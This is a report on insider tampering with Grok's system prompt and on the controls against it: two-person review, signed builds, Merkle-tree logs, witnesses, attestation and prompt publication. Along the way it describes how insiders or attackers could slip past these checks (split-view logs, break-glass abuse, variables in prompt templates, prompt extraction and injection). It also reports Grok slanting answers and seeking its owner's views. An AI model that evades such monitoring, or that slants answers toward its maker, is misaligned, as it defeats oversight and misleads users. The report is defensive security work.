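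The Decoder inferred a deliberate change because the new answer stayed the same through rephrasing and follow-up questions. Both Grok 2 and Grok 3 gave it, which suggests a shared prompt or search setting more than the retraining of a single model. This does not prove that someone edited the prompt, because a model can favor its owner without such an instruction, as when Grok 4 later looked up Musk's views before answering some questions. Even if xAI approved the April change, the employee in February could have acted alone.

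The rogue-employee explanation is plausible for February because a co-founder gave it immediately, the motive fits what xAI had just done, and users had seen the exact instruction. It also fits the known facts for May, but almost the only evidence for it is xAI's own account. The similarity between the two edits could mean that others had learned from one person's mistake how easy the prompt was to change, or that staff believed such edits were welcome. Either would reflect badly on xAI as well as on whoever made the edit.

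### Later disclosures and similar claims

As of early December 2026, neither xAI nor its successor appears to have released the records of the May edit or identified the person responsible. The most relevant later allegations come from Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who sued the company in June 2026. He says xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety findings to its leadership, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026).

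Kim's complaint does not blame Musk for every failure. His lawyers say that Musk told staff to follow the law and put safety processes in place, but that another co-founder, Jimmy Ba, ignored him, according to eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns*. They also accuse Ba of trying to avoid safety testing that the EU required. No court has ruled on these claims. If true, they would make weak controls on Grok's prompt more plausible, but they would not show who edited it. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reported that a former xAI engineer also described safety problems with Grok and his dismissal at a New York City Council hearing in October 2026.

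Later explanations have attributed Grok's behavior to outsiders. In November 2025, when Grok was praising Musk in absurd terms, he blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning that users had deliberately worded their questions to get such answers. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) gives a similar explanation for an incident in August 2026, when Grok falsely accused Musk and called for an assassination. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. The headline credits this explanation to Grok itself, but a chatbot cannot reliably tell why it produced an earlier answer.

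No other developer appears to have blamed an unauthorized staff edit for the behavior of a chatbot in public use. ByteDance's accusation concerned research training. OpenAI attributed GPT-4o's flattery in 2025 to its own approved updates, and Anthropic gave a similar explanation for Claude Code's problems in 2026. Unauthorized edits may be rare elsewhere, or other companies may have corrected them without disclosing them. That would be much easier if the effects were less conspicuous than Grok's comments about South Africa in a thread about baseball.

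### What evidence would decide

The company's records could probably answer most of the questions about May. The prompt's version history should show which account made the edit and whether anyone approved it. Login records could show whether the account's owner was using their normal device, which would help rule out a stolen password.

Records from the review system would show how the edit bypassed it, for example whether an administrator overrode the check or someone changed the text directly on a server. It would also help to know who had used that route before. If senior engineers used it every week, the May edit broke a rule that xAI was not enforcing, and calling it the act of one rogue employee would be misleading. Deliberate evasion would be much more likely if nobody had ever used that route.

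The text of the edit would help establish intent. An instruction to give a certain answer when asked about South Africa would support Golbeck's theory of a botched edit. An instruction to raise the subject everywhere would suggest either a protest or a wish to embarrass the company. Messages from the preceding days might show whether anyone had asked for the change.

xAI would not have to publish any of this in raw form. It could let an outside investigator examine the records and report the findings without naming the employee. The investigator would need some assurance that nobody had altered the logs. Even intact logs would not record a request that someone made in conversation.

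## Change control and tamper-evident logs for deployed prompts

A company can set up its systems so that no employee acting alone can change a live prompt without leaving a record. Its servers accept only text that a second person has approved, and a separate program keeps checking that the servers still use that text. Google has applied rules like these to its own software for years. AI developers have published much less about how they control prompts, which often reach the model by routes that the controls on code do not cover. Banerjee and Aarne consider access controls and tamper-proof logging at AI companies badly underdeveloped, and doubt that market pressure alone will fix this.

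### One prompt edit from proposal to release

An engineer who wants to change a chatbot's system prompt, for example to keep replies under 100 words, proposes the edit in a version control system so that it can be traced. Under SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software from tampering, the system should also take each editor's name from a verified login and stop people from rewriting the edit history. Otherwise an insider could put someone else's name on an edit, as happened in a 2003 attack on Linux, or erase the record of it afterwards. Even with these protections, an administrator may be able to switch one off, make a change and switch it back on.

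A colleague then reads the edit and approves it, which stops an engineer acting alone. The approval must apply only to the exact text the colleague read, or the engineer could get a harmless sentence approved and then replace it. It must also apply to only one product, so a line approved for an internal test chatbot needs a new approval before it goes into the public one. SLSA does not address accomplices, reviewers who approve without reading, or harmful edits that look harmless. Reviewers miss many planted flaws in code, though a few sentences of English should be easier to judge.

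Next, an automatic test runs the model with the new prompt on a fixed set of questions and compares the answers with those from the old one. This catches careless edits. A few dozen ordinary questions would probably have exposed the May 2025 edit to Grok's prompt. But the test can't detect an instruction about a subject the questions don't cover, and an insider who knows the questions can write around them. The company can keep some questions secret from the people who edit prompts, and replace them regularly.

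After the test, a locked-down build machine takes the approved text directly from version control, packages it and adds a digital signature. Anyone can check the signature, but producing it requires a secret key that no employee can read. The servers reject any prompt without a valid signature, so an insider cannot paste text onto a server or release it from a private copy. Attackers can still target the build machine. In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020, intruders compromised the system that built the company's network software and used it to insert malicious code into each build.

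The company first gives the new prompt to a small share of users, say 1%, and watches for complaints. If the edit is plainly bad, the other 99% never see its effects. A narrow edit can still get through. If the service sends 10 million replies a day, 100,000 of them will use the new prompt on the first day. An instruction that affects one reply in 10,000 would change about ten of these, which nobody is likely to notice.

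Once all users have the new prompt, a monitoring program repeatedly fetches a fingerprint of the prompt each server is using and compares it with the approved version. This exposes edits made directly on a server. The fingerprint has to cover the complete text, or the check could miss old instructions like those that returned to Grok in July 2025. But someone who controls a server can make it return the approved prompt's fingerprint while it uses a different prompt.

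### Why prompts escape the controls on code

A company with strict code review can still have a prompt that one person can change alone. Prompt writers often include product and policy staff who do not use version control. Engineers may build them an admin panel, a web page with a text box that saves directly to a database. Reviewers check the panel's code once but may never check the prompts that people later type into it.

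Feature flags, settings that turn part of a product on or off without a new release, create a similar gap. A team might use one to try two wordings on different groups of users. Anyone who can change the flag can change what the model receives without leaving an edit in the code repository.

Prompts that the software assembles at run time are even harder to control. The model usually receives a base prompt combined with the date, the user's preferences, descriptions of tools and instructions for handling search results. Ten optional pieces can produce 1,024 different prompts, and a reviewer may see only the piece that changed. Assembled prompts are also harder to monitor, because a prompt that contains the user's name has a different fingerprint for each user. The monitoring program therefore has to fingerprint the fixed pieces separately and check that the variable ones contain only what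 they should, such as a valid date.

A poorly worded exception can have the same effect. In one of SLSA's examples, a company requires two people for every change except changes to documentation, which it recognizes by the file ending ".md". An attacker then disguises a harmful program as a documentation file. Prompts are plain text, and a team could easily keep them in .md files, in which case an attacker could use the exception to change them without disguising anything.

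The company can close these gaps and still keep the tools. Saving an edit in the admin panel or changing a flag can create a proposed change that a colleague has to approve. The servers then need to reject text from any other source, because if staff can skip approval under pressure, an insider who intends to tamper with a prompt can skip it too.

### Binary Authorization for Borg and SLSA

Google's services run on Borg, a system that starts programs and distributes them across the company's machines. Google (2019) presented Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB), a check on what Borg may run, as protection against insiders and against outsiders who have stolen an employee's login. *Binary Authorization for Borg* explains how the check works.

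Each service needs credentials for its identity before it can access user data. The service's owners write a policy that defines which code may run under that identity, and changes to the policy require review. When someone asks Borg to start a program, Borg checks with BAB before issuing the credentials. If the program does not meet the policy, Borg will not start it, even if the person asking has permission to launch programs for that service.

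By default, the policy requires the code to come from Google's main repository, where at least one engineer other than the author must approve each change. An isolated build system must produce the program and a signed record of its sources. Google keeps those sources for at least 18 months. Mukherjee (2021), in *The Chromium Chronicle #23*, described similar signed records for builds of the Chrome browser.

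The default policy also covers the settings that someone supplies when launching a program. A prompt among these settings would need review like any other code. BAB's check at launch might not cover a prompt that the program fetches from a database later, because that prompt would not be among the settings. The company would need to build a similar check into the program itself.

BAB rechecks running programs at least once a day and notifies the service's owners of any that no longer comply. A daily check is too slow for prompts, since Grok's May and July failures could each have started and ended between two checks. The alert should also go to someone outside the team, because the insider may be one of the owners.

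Google allows looser policies for services without access to sensitive data, and other services can occasionally opt out of the check at launch if they give an adequate reason. Google also found that review before release does not suit some work, notably machine-learning code that researchers change repeatedly. It uses "alternative controls" for that work but does not describe them. This is a large exception for an AI developer, but it should not extend to a finished chatbot's system prompt, which is short and changes less often.

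Google turned the main ideas behind BAB into the open SLSA specification. SLSA (2025) added requirements for source code in version 1.2, which came out that November. SLSA's *Source* sets them out in four levels, which a company could apply to a repository of prompts:

| Level | Requirement | Effect on a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version control | Each version has its own identifier |
| 2 | Permanent history, with evidence of who made each change | Nobody can quietly remove or replace an old version |
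| 3 | Rules that the system enforces | The system can refuse an edit that has not passed its tests |
| 4 | Agreement of two trusted people | No one person can change the approved text |

A company can't claim a level for any period when it had switched off the relevant rule. If an administrator disables review for ten minutes, the company has to restart its record of continuous enforcement. Anyone who checks the evidence can then see the lapse, as long as the administrator cannot forge the evidence.

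SLSA does not protect users from a company that intends to deceive them. If two employees approve a manipulative prompt because management wants it, the prompt can reach level 4.

There is little public data on the burden these controls impose. Lees and Chuvakin (2025), in *How Google Does It*, report that Google launches more than 4 billion containers (packaged programs) a week, so the check has to be automatic. They do not report how much the check delays a release or how many unauthorized changes it has stopped. When Google introduced it gradually, first reporting violations without blocking them, its operations staff ended up spending more time fixing problems than preventing them. Google now usually enforces the rules on new projects almost from the start.

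Human approval causes more delay when the text changes often. SLSA gives the example of a team that merges 60 changes an hour, leaving each reviewer about a minute before the version under review is out of date. A company that edits its prompt a few times a week would not have this problem. Convenience also affects whether people sign their work. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) notes that few developers signed the models they uploaded to Hugging Face, probably because managing the keys took effort and signing slowed the upload. If the build system signs prompts automatically, the people who write them have no keys to manage.

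### Break-glass access

Break-glass access lets an engineer act without the normal approval in an emergency, such as when a chatbot starts producing dangerous replies at night and the only approver is asleep. Using it is meant to raise an alert and lead to a later review. In Google's system, an engineer can override BAB with an emergency flag and must give a reason. BAB logs the reason with a reference to a snapshot of the code, then notifies the service's team and the central security team.

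Apple is more doubtful about emergency access. *Private Cloud Compute* argues that even if a company controls well who can use an emergency interface, it can be "exceptionally difficult" to limit what they do with it. For instance, an administrator backing up a failing server could accidentally copy users' private data. Apple left remote command-line access out of the servers it designed for private AI requests.

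A company can avoid part of this problem for prompts by offering narrow emergency actions instead of general server access. An engineer on duty could turn off the chatbot or restore an earlier signed prompt, but not write new text. Only recent versions should be available, because Grok's July failure showed that a company's old instructions can do harm when they return.

Some emergencies do call for new wording, as when OpenAI changed GPT-4o's prompt on a Sunday night to reduce its flattery. The system could let one person release an emergency line that expires after four hours unless a second person approves it. Someone who was not involved would review the incident the next working day. An insider could still do several hours of damage, or wait for a real emergency and use it as cover. The security team would also have to track how often people use the procedure, since people soon ignore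 an alert that arrives every day.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Administrators of a version control system may be able to rewrite its history, so a company also needs a tamper-evident log, which uses hashes to show whether records have been changed. A hash is a fixed-length number computed from a text, and changing a single comma in the text produces a completely different number. With a standard method such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts that have the same hash.

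The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which the program computes each new hash from the new prompt and the hash before it:

hₙ = H(promptₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone alters the third of eight prompts in a hash chain, the hashes from the third to the eighth all change. An insider who controls the log could recompute all six, so the chain exposes the edit only if someone else has kept a copy of one of the original six. Checking an old entry is also slow. Confirming that the first prompt belongs to a chain of a million requires working through every later entry.

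A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. A program hashes each prompt, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one hash, called the root, is left. A draft standard from the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, uses this structure for its logs.

A toy hash can combine two numbers by multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the results, and keeping the remainder after dividing by 97. The first row below lists example hashes for eight prompt versions. The first pair gives 3 × 12 + 7 × 47 = 365, which leaves a remainder of 74. The last column shows the results if someone secretly edits version 6 and its hash changes from 91 to 18.

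| Part of the tree | Original | After the edit to version 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions 1 to 8 | 12, 47, 83, 25, 60, 91, 34, 77 | 12, 47, 83, 25, 60, 18, 34, 77 |
| Pairs (1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8) | 74, 36, 41, 59 | 74, 36, 15, 59 |
| Groups of four (1–4, 5–8) | 86, 51 | 86, 70 |
| Root | 33 | 69 |

Suppose an auditor has the original text of version 6 and a trusted copy of the root, 33. The company can prove that the log includes this version by supplying only three hashes: 60 for version 5, 59 for versions 7 and 8, and 86 for versions 1 to 4. The auditor hashes the text to get 91 and combines 60 with 91 to get 41. Combining 41 with 59 gives 51, and combining 86 with 51 gives 33, which matches the root. The auditor does not need to see any of the other seven prompts.

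The secret edit changes four of the tree's 15 numbers, including the root. Anyone who kept the original root, 33, can tell that something in the history has changed. In this toy version, an altered prompt would still match by chance about once in 97 tries, and a forger could easily work backwards to a match. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible results and no known shortcut for finding a match.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of eight entries needs three hashes, and one for a million entries needs about 20, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, so the proof is small enough to check for every release.

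The company also has to prove that it has only added to the log. If a ninth version has the hash 55, combining the old root, 33, with 55 gives a new root of 96. Someone who knows the old root needs only the 55 to confirm that the company added an entry and left the first eight unchanged. This is called a consistency proof, and longer logs need a few more hashes for it.

A prompt log must record every release, including one that restores an old prompt. Google's *Transparent Logging*, a guide to the company's log software, describes an option that rejects an entry if the log already contains an equivalent one. This suits some records, but a prompt log that rejected identical text would have no record of a company restoring an old prompt. Comparing the release number and time as well as the text would solve the problem.

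A company can log hashes of its prompts and keep the text private. Outsiders would then learn when a prompt changed, but not how. If the company later published the text, outsiders could check it against the logged hash. If xAI had kept such a log, it could have released the May edit months later and proved that the wording was genuine. The company should add a long random number to each prompt before hashing it, because someone who knew the old prompt could otherwise guess a short edit and check the guess against the hash.

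### Why the log needs outside witnesses

An operator can defeat all of this by keeping two logs, a technique engineers call a split view. Auditors see a log containing only approved prompts, while users' software receives a root from a second log that also contains the unapproved prompt. Each log is internally consistent, so a person who sees only one will find nothing wrong.

Independent witnesses make a split view harder to create. transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* explains that a witness checks that the log has only grown since its last visit, then signs the current root. Users' software accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. An honest witness will not sign two conflicting histories. If the software requires signatures from four of five witnesses, at least three would have to sign both histories for a split view to succeed.

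The witnesses' signing keys also need protection. Witnesses do not store the roots they have signed, so misuse of a stolen key is hard to detect afterwards. One project keeps the keys in custom hardware, and transparency.dev proposes protected cloud servers as an alternative.

The best-known logs of this type list the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Apple trusts a certificate log only if it shows everyone consistent views and is available 99% of the time, which allows more than three and a half days of downtime a year. If a chatbot stopped answering whenever it could not reach its prompt log, that log would need to be more reliable, or the chatbot would need to be allowed to keep using the last prompt it had checked.

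Even for certificates, checking is incomplete. A log's signed receipt is only a promise to include a certificate, and someone has to look in the log to find out whether the operator kept it. Sachde points out that browsers do not do this for every certificate. They rely partly on requiring receipts from two logs.

### Proving which prompt and model a server uses

Even a perfect log of approved prompts doesn't prove that the servers use them. Remote attestation can provide some of the missing evidence. When a server starts, a security chip computes hashes, called measurements, of the software it loads. The chip signs the measurements with a key that the operator cannot extract. Another computer can then check the signature and compare the measurements with a public log before it sends any data.

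Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. It publishes the measurements of all the software that runs on the servers in an append-only log. A user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose measurements match the log can read it. An Apple employee who put unlogged software on a server would therefore receive no readable requests there.

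The design also makes it hard to treat one user differently from the rest. The system that distributes requests does not receive the sender's identity, and an outside company hides the sender's IP address. These measures are meant to protect private data, but they would also hinder an insider who wanted to give one politician or journalist a different model.

Outsiders can examine the software too. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) describes tools that let researchers inspect a release and run it on a Mac. They may have to wait, because Apple can take up to 90 days to publish the software after logging a release. Until then, they can see that the release exists but may not know what it does.

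On June 8, 2026, Apple announced that it was extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a new permanent ledger of the hardware there. Apple requires evidence from security hardware made by at least two independent suppliers for the components that could leak user data if compromised. The full set of protections was not in place at the start, and Apple planned to phase it in over the summer. Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of its controls over how servers join the system.

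Attestation covers a system prompt only if the measurements cover it. Apple protects its code and models against changes on the server, but it can also adjust some behavior while a server is running. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, reproduces a contents list of Apple's security guide that includes "runtime-configurable properties and cloud-distributed assets". The list does not mention system prompts. If a prompt were delivered in one of these ways, the measured software would have to check it too.

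A company that edits prompts often could avoid publishing new software for each edit by releasing measured software that refuses any prompt or model whose hash is missing from the log. Staff could then change the prompt within minutes, but only to a logged version. The software would also need to reject withdrawn versions, since Grok's old instructions could have passed a check that tested only whether they had once been in use. Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper*, on the company's private AI service, covers expiration and revocation for this kind of release.

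Other private AI services use parts of the same approach. Tinfoil, a hosting company, has users' software check a signed hardware report and compare the code with a public log. Google had an outside auditor check the design of its Private AI Compute service and promised deeper independent verification later. NCC Group (2025) reviewed that service's log and its administrators' access.

These systems depend on trustworthy software on the user's side. An iPhone can refuse to contact an unlogged server because Apple has built the check into the phone. A check in a web page is weaker, because the chatbot's operator usually supplies the page and could supply one that skips the check. Apple wrote in 2024 that browsers had no widely deployed way to confirm what software a cloud AI service was running. Flaws in the security chip or a mistake in the measured code would also undermine the proof.

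### Administrators and AI agents

An administrator who controls the prompt servers, the log and the program that compares them could change a prompt and log it as an approved version, and every check would still pass. Separate teams should therefore run the three systems, and no one should have administrator rights on more than one. Hosting the log at another company provides more separation. For example, according to sysdesign-wiki, a collection of notes on system design, Cloudflare keeps a log of the key records it signs for Meta's encrypted backups.

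Microsoft has tried to reduce the power of log administrators through its Signing Transparency service. IOActive's *Microsoft Signing Transparency Service Security Assessment* (2025) lists the service's intended guarantees, including open-source code, proof that an entry is on the ledger and operation inside protected hardware. The service's rules determine what may enter the ledger. If those rules required two employee signatures, an administrator could not add a false approval without stealing or borrowing someone's key.

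AI agents make it harder to tell who approved an edit. SLSA's highest level for source code requires two trusted persons, whom it defines as human, to agree to an edit. But it lets an organization permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from review, such as a program that copies code between repositories, if no single person can influence the robot. An AI agent that edits prompts on an engineer's instructions would fail this condition, so its edits should need the same human approval as the engineer's own.

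An engineer could use an agent's account as the second person in a two-person review. To prevent this, SLSA suggests barring bot accounts from contributing and reviewing, or requiring more human reviewers when bots take part. As with code, the log should name the person who requested each of the agent's edits. If the agent runs on a schedule and nobody requested the edit, the company needs to have already named someone responsible for what the agent does.

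## Publishing system prompts as an outside check

The checks inside a company's release process depend on its own staff. If the company also publishes its system prompts, outsiders can do some of the checking. An insider who tampers with the live prompt must then either let the edit appear in the published copy, where anyone can read it, or leave that copy unchanged and hope nobody notices the mismatch. The risk of discovery in either case might deter some insiders.

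Outsiders can look for differences between the published and deployed prompts by comparing the published text with the chatbot's behavior or with a copy of the prompt obtained from the model. xAI began publishing Grok's prompt only after Grok's remarks about "white genocide" in May 2025. If it had been doing so already, and the published text had not mentioned South Africa, readers could have worked out within minutes that the remarks came from something other than that text.

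### What developers publish

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compared seven AI companies and found that only Anthropic and xAI published their chatbots' system prompts. OpenAI and Google published none. Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai) let anyone download their models and run them with any prompt, but did not disclose the prompts on their own hosted services. The institute's next comparison, published that December, added Alibaba, which also published no system prompts.

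The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies and uses evidence up to June 3, still credits only Anthropic and xAI for system prompt transparency. Neither meets its standard for full transparency, which requires releasing the exact prompts in use, keeping version histories, and explaining the main design decisions. The table combines the index with later information about Anthropic and what some companies publish about their coding agents.

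| Developer | Chatbot prompt | Tool instructions | Edit history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One version for each current model | No | Dated entries |
| xAI | Grok 3, Grok 4 and the bot on X; last updated December 2025 | A short list of abilities in the Grok 3 file | Yes, on GitHub |
| OpenAI | None, though the instructions for its coding agent Codex are public | No | No |
| Google, Meta | None | No | No |
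| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba | None | No | No |
| Mistral | None, though the prompts for its coding agent Vibe are public | No | No |

Anthropic released a system prompt once in March 2024 and has published them regularly since August 2024. By June 2026, the institute had counted 25 updates across 13 models. The published text leaves out descriptions of the model's tools, such as web search, and does not apply to customers who reach the model through Anthropic's programming interface (API). In late November 2026, Anthropic stated on its *System prompts* page that the page gives one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off, and that other chats use versions it does not publish. A month earlier, the page had not mentioned unpublished versions.

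These omissions matter because an edit to the search instructions can slant a model's answers, as the February 2025 edit to Grok's prompt was meant to do. If someone at Anthropic added a similar line to a version of the system prompt used with web search, the published prompt would not change.

Anthropic lists each version of its published system prompts by date. Willison says in *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”* that he had an AI agent turn the archive into Git commits, so readers can see line by line what changed between versions. He wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major lab publishing the prompts for its chat products. He did not count xAI, whose published prompts were four months old by then.

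Companies are more open about coding agents, partly because these programs run on the customer's computer. In its public instructions for Codex, OpenAI tells GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins, gremlins or raccoons unless clearly relevant. Anthropic's Claude Code is closed source, but Willison obtained its prompt by intercepting what the program sent. A user can't do this with an ordinary chatbot, because the company adds the prompt on its own servers.

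### How xAI's repository has performed

xAI's public repository of prompts is the best test so far of whether publication exposes changes, because xAI opened it in response to tampering. It failed its first serious test within two months. On July 10, 2025, while Grok's antisemitic posts were still in the news, Willison guessed that the cause was a pair of lines in the published prompt, about media bias and "politically incorrect" claims. Two days later xAI blamed different instructions. Willison searched the repository's history for one of them, the line about not being afraid to offend people, and found that it had never been there. An incomplete record had probably pointed a careful reader to the wrong lines.

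Willison concluded that xAI was updating the repository by hand and recommended that it publish each new prompt automatically when it goes live. Copying by hand would explain the gap, because a person copying the current prompt would have had no reason to include the old instructions that xAI's code update had restored. An unauthorized edit would also be missing from the repository, because whoever updates it wouldn't know about the edit.

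The repository worked better as a check a few days later. Grok 4 had been searching for Musk's opinions before answering some questions, and when users asked for its surname it sometimes repeated the "MechaHitler" joke it had found online. According to Willison's *13 posts tagged “xai”*, xAI published its corrections to the prompt as separate commits. Readers could see the exact sentences it had added and, later, that it had extended one by three words. But xAI had approved these changes and wanted people to see them.

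xAI promised in May 2025 to keep the repository up to date. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the repository's activity, showed at the end of May 2026 that the last commit was six months old. The institute likewise gives December 2025 as the last update. The files it lists cover Grok 3 and Grok 4, although the model it assessed was Grok 4.1. It is unclear whether xAI's successor has updated the repository since.

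Both pages nevertheless describe the repository as current. The institute writes that xAI "regularly releases" its prompts, and SourcePulse calls the repository "actively updated", although dates a few lines away contradict both claims. Evidently, a company can still get some credit for publishing its prompts after it has stopped.

In July 2026 the company also released the code and prompts of Grok Build, its coding agent, after users discovered that the program could upload whole folders of their files. It published everything in a single commit, so outsiders can see the prompts from that day but not how they had changed before then.

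### Instructions that a template does not show

Most of what xAI published is templates, which contain fixed text and commands that the server follows when it assembles the prompt for a conversation. A Chinese article that reprinted the Grok 3 template, *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版,Chat、Search、DeepSearch 全功能通通带回家!* (2025), shows two of these commands. One removes the sentence about searching the web if search is disabled, and the other adds instructions about remembering earlier conversations if memory is on. A reader can't tell from the template which version of the prompt a particular user received.

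Switches are a fairly small problem because the optional text is still in the file. A template can also contain a variable that the server replaces with text from somewhere else, such as the date or a user's preferred style. The published file shows the variable's name but not its contents. An insider who could change the contents could insert a paragraph of political instructions, and the published template would still be accurate. Any text that code adds after the server has filled in the template would also be missing from the published file.

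A company can close most of this gap by publishing the contents of every variable that is the same for all users. For the other variables, it can publish the rules its monitoring program uses to check them. Text specific to one user, such as saved preferences, is private, but the company can show it to that user.

A copy of the prompt extracted from the model can sometimes show which options were on. In phrawzty (2025), in *Grok (x.ai) prompt [2025-04-27]*, a user posted, 19 days before the date on the official release, what Grok 3 had given as its prompt. The opening lists the same abilities in the same order as xAI's template, including search and memory, so both were presumably on for that user. The match is also good evidence that Grok had repeated real instructions and that xAI had published real ones, at least for that part of the prompt.

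### Leaked prompts and what a model can recite

Volunteers collect system prompts that users have extracted, which gives the public some view of the prompts used by companies that publish none. One large collection, described in *How to use*, has folders for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and keeps older versions. It includes prompts for Grok 4.1 Beta and Grok 4.2, neither of which the institute found in xAI's own repository. It also covers products such as Claude for Excel and ChatGPT's voice mode.

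These collections are a patchy check. To catch an unauthorized edit, a volunteer has to extract the prompt while the edit is live, and the May 2025 edit to Grok lasted only hours. The date on a leaked copy shows when someone obtained it, which may be weeks after the company changed the text. Nobody can easily tell a forged or incomplete copy from a real one unless other people extract the same text.

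Asking a model for its prompt is also unreliable. The model may invent or paraphrase the text, and the operator may block the answer or instruct the model to give a harmless substitute. A model that can search the web may repeat a published prompt instead of its own. Willison raised this possibility in July 2025, when a user tried to extract the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's most expensive version, and got text that looked like the prompt of the ordinary Grok 4. Willison could not tell whether the two products shared a prompt.

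Text that a model recites may also come from its weights. The Future of Life Institute describes a document of about 14,000 tokens that a user extracted from Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic confirmed that the document was authentic, but it was training material, not the system prompt. The extraction still revealed something important about how Anthropic shapes the model.

Repeating an extraction makes the result more trustworthy. When Willison asked ChatGPT in several different ways for the instructions behind its study mode, he got the same text each time and concluded that it was probably real. If the model were inventing its answer, the wording would probably vary. Consistency is weaker evidence if the company intends to deceive, because a substitute prepared in advance would also come out the same each time.

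Indirect tests can show that hidden text exists even when the model won't repeat it. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API, without supplying any prompt of his own. It answered correctly, which meant OpenAI was adding text its customers could not see. Another user extracted what seemed to be the whole hidden prompt, including an answer-length setting of 3 out of 10. Willison couldn't confirm the text, but when he asked GPT-5 about that setting, it also gave about 3. He objected to the hidden text because developers who build products on a model need to know everything it receives.

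### Objections to publication

A published prompt can help people who want to attack the chatbot. In December 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that Grok's prompt began with the user's name, handle and location. An attacker could therefore plant instructions that affected only one person or one country. But Rehberger discovered this five months before xAI published any prompts, so keeping the prompt secret had not protected users. A company can still withhold a few lines that would help attackers, such as its rules for detecting fraud. An outside auditor would need to read those lines, because otherwise an insider could hide an edit among them.

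Another objection to publishing prompts is that they contain commercially valuable work. OpenAI wrote the instructions for study mode with teachers, scientists and education specialists, and Willison was struck that a company could create a whole new feature by writing a prompt. The objection is weaker because the text is easy to get. Willison obtained the study mode prompt by asking for it, and a competitor could do the same. Secrecy mostly keeps the prompt from people who would not think to ask or would not trust the answer.

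The danger of false assurance is harder to dismiss, since xAI's repository created it in July 2025 and again in 2026. A company can reduce it by stating which products and settings the published text covers and when it last checked the text against the live system. Anthropic's recent wording is a good example, because a reader who knows that the search versions are missing will not take the published prompt as proof that nobody has tampered with those versions.

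Publishing a system prompt also reveals nothing about tampering with the weights. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* notes that Grok 4 consulted Musk's opinions on subjects such as abortion and immigration, although the official prompt did not tell it to. xAI explained that the model knew who had made it and searched for views to align itself with. If an insider had trained this behavior into the model, the published prompt would have looked the same. A complete and accurate prompt can still narrow the search for a cause, because investigators who find nothing in it can turn to the training data and the weights.

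### Making publication verifiable

Willison's proposal to publish prompts automatically would be the most useful improvement. The system that releases a prompt to the servers would simultaneously post the same text to the public page, with a timestamp and version number. Any edit an insider made through the normal release process would then become public, and bypassing that process would create a mismatch between the published and deployed prompts that the company's internal monitoring could detect. If the company has a tamper-evident log and attestation of its servers, outsiders could use them to check that the published text is the text in use.

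Independent sampling can help where a company has neither. Testers would use ordinary-looking accounts in different countries, so the company or an insider could not easily give them a clean prompt. They would regularly ask a fixed set of questions, extract the prompt where they could, and compare the results with the published version.

The number of samples needed depends on how many conversations the edit affects. If it affects a fraction f of them at random, at least one of n samples includes the edit with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, the same formula as for several code reviewers. For an edit in 1% of conversations, about 300 samples give a 95% chance, and for one in 0.1%, about 3,000. The formula can overstate the chance of sampling a targeted edit. If an insider changes the prompt only for users in one country, samples from other countries will never include it. Even when a sample includes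 the edit, the tester still has to recognize it from the answer or the extracted text.

How often testers check also matters. One check a day, at a random time, has a one in six chance of falling while a four-hour edit is live, but at least one hourly check always would. Hourly checks would also have given testers 16 chances to spot the instructions that returned to Grok in July 2025, though users noticed those on their own.

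### Government demands for prompts

Governments can demand prompts that companies will not publish. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to include the system prompt in a report to the regulator. OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed the code, and xAI has signed its safety chapter, so all four have agreed to give a regulator more than they currently show the public.

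In the United States, the demands come mainly through federal purchasing rules. An executive order of July 2025 requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and politically neutral. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget office, tells agencies how to apply the order. They must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. Agencies that decide they need more information can also request items from a second list, which includes system prompts. The memo advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, compelling vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

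Many agencies buy AI through a reseller or a software company that adds its own instructions. Under the memo's optional list, agencies may also ask these vendors to disclose any system prompts or filters they have added. A tampered line could come from either the original developer or the vendor, so an agency that saw only the developer's prompt might miss it.

The memo's definition of neutrality also favors disclosure. It forbids developers to encode ideological judgments deliberately unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A vendor could argue that a slanted instruction is acceptable if users can read it, but the clause would not excuse a secret edit like the one made to Grok in February 2025.

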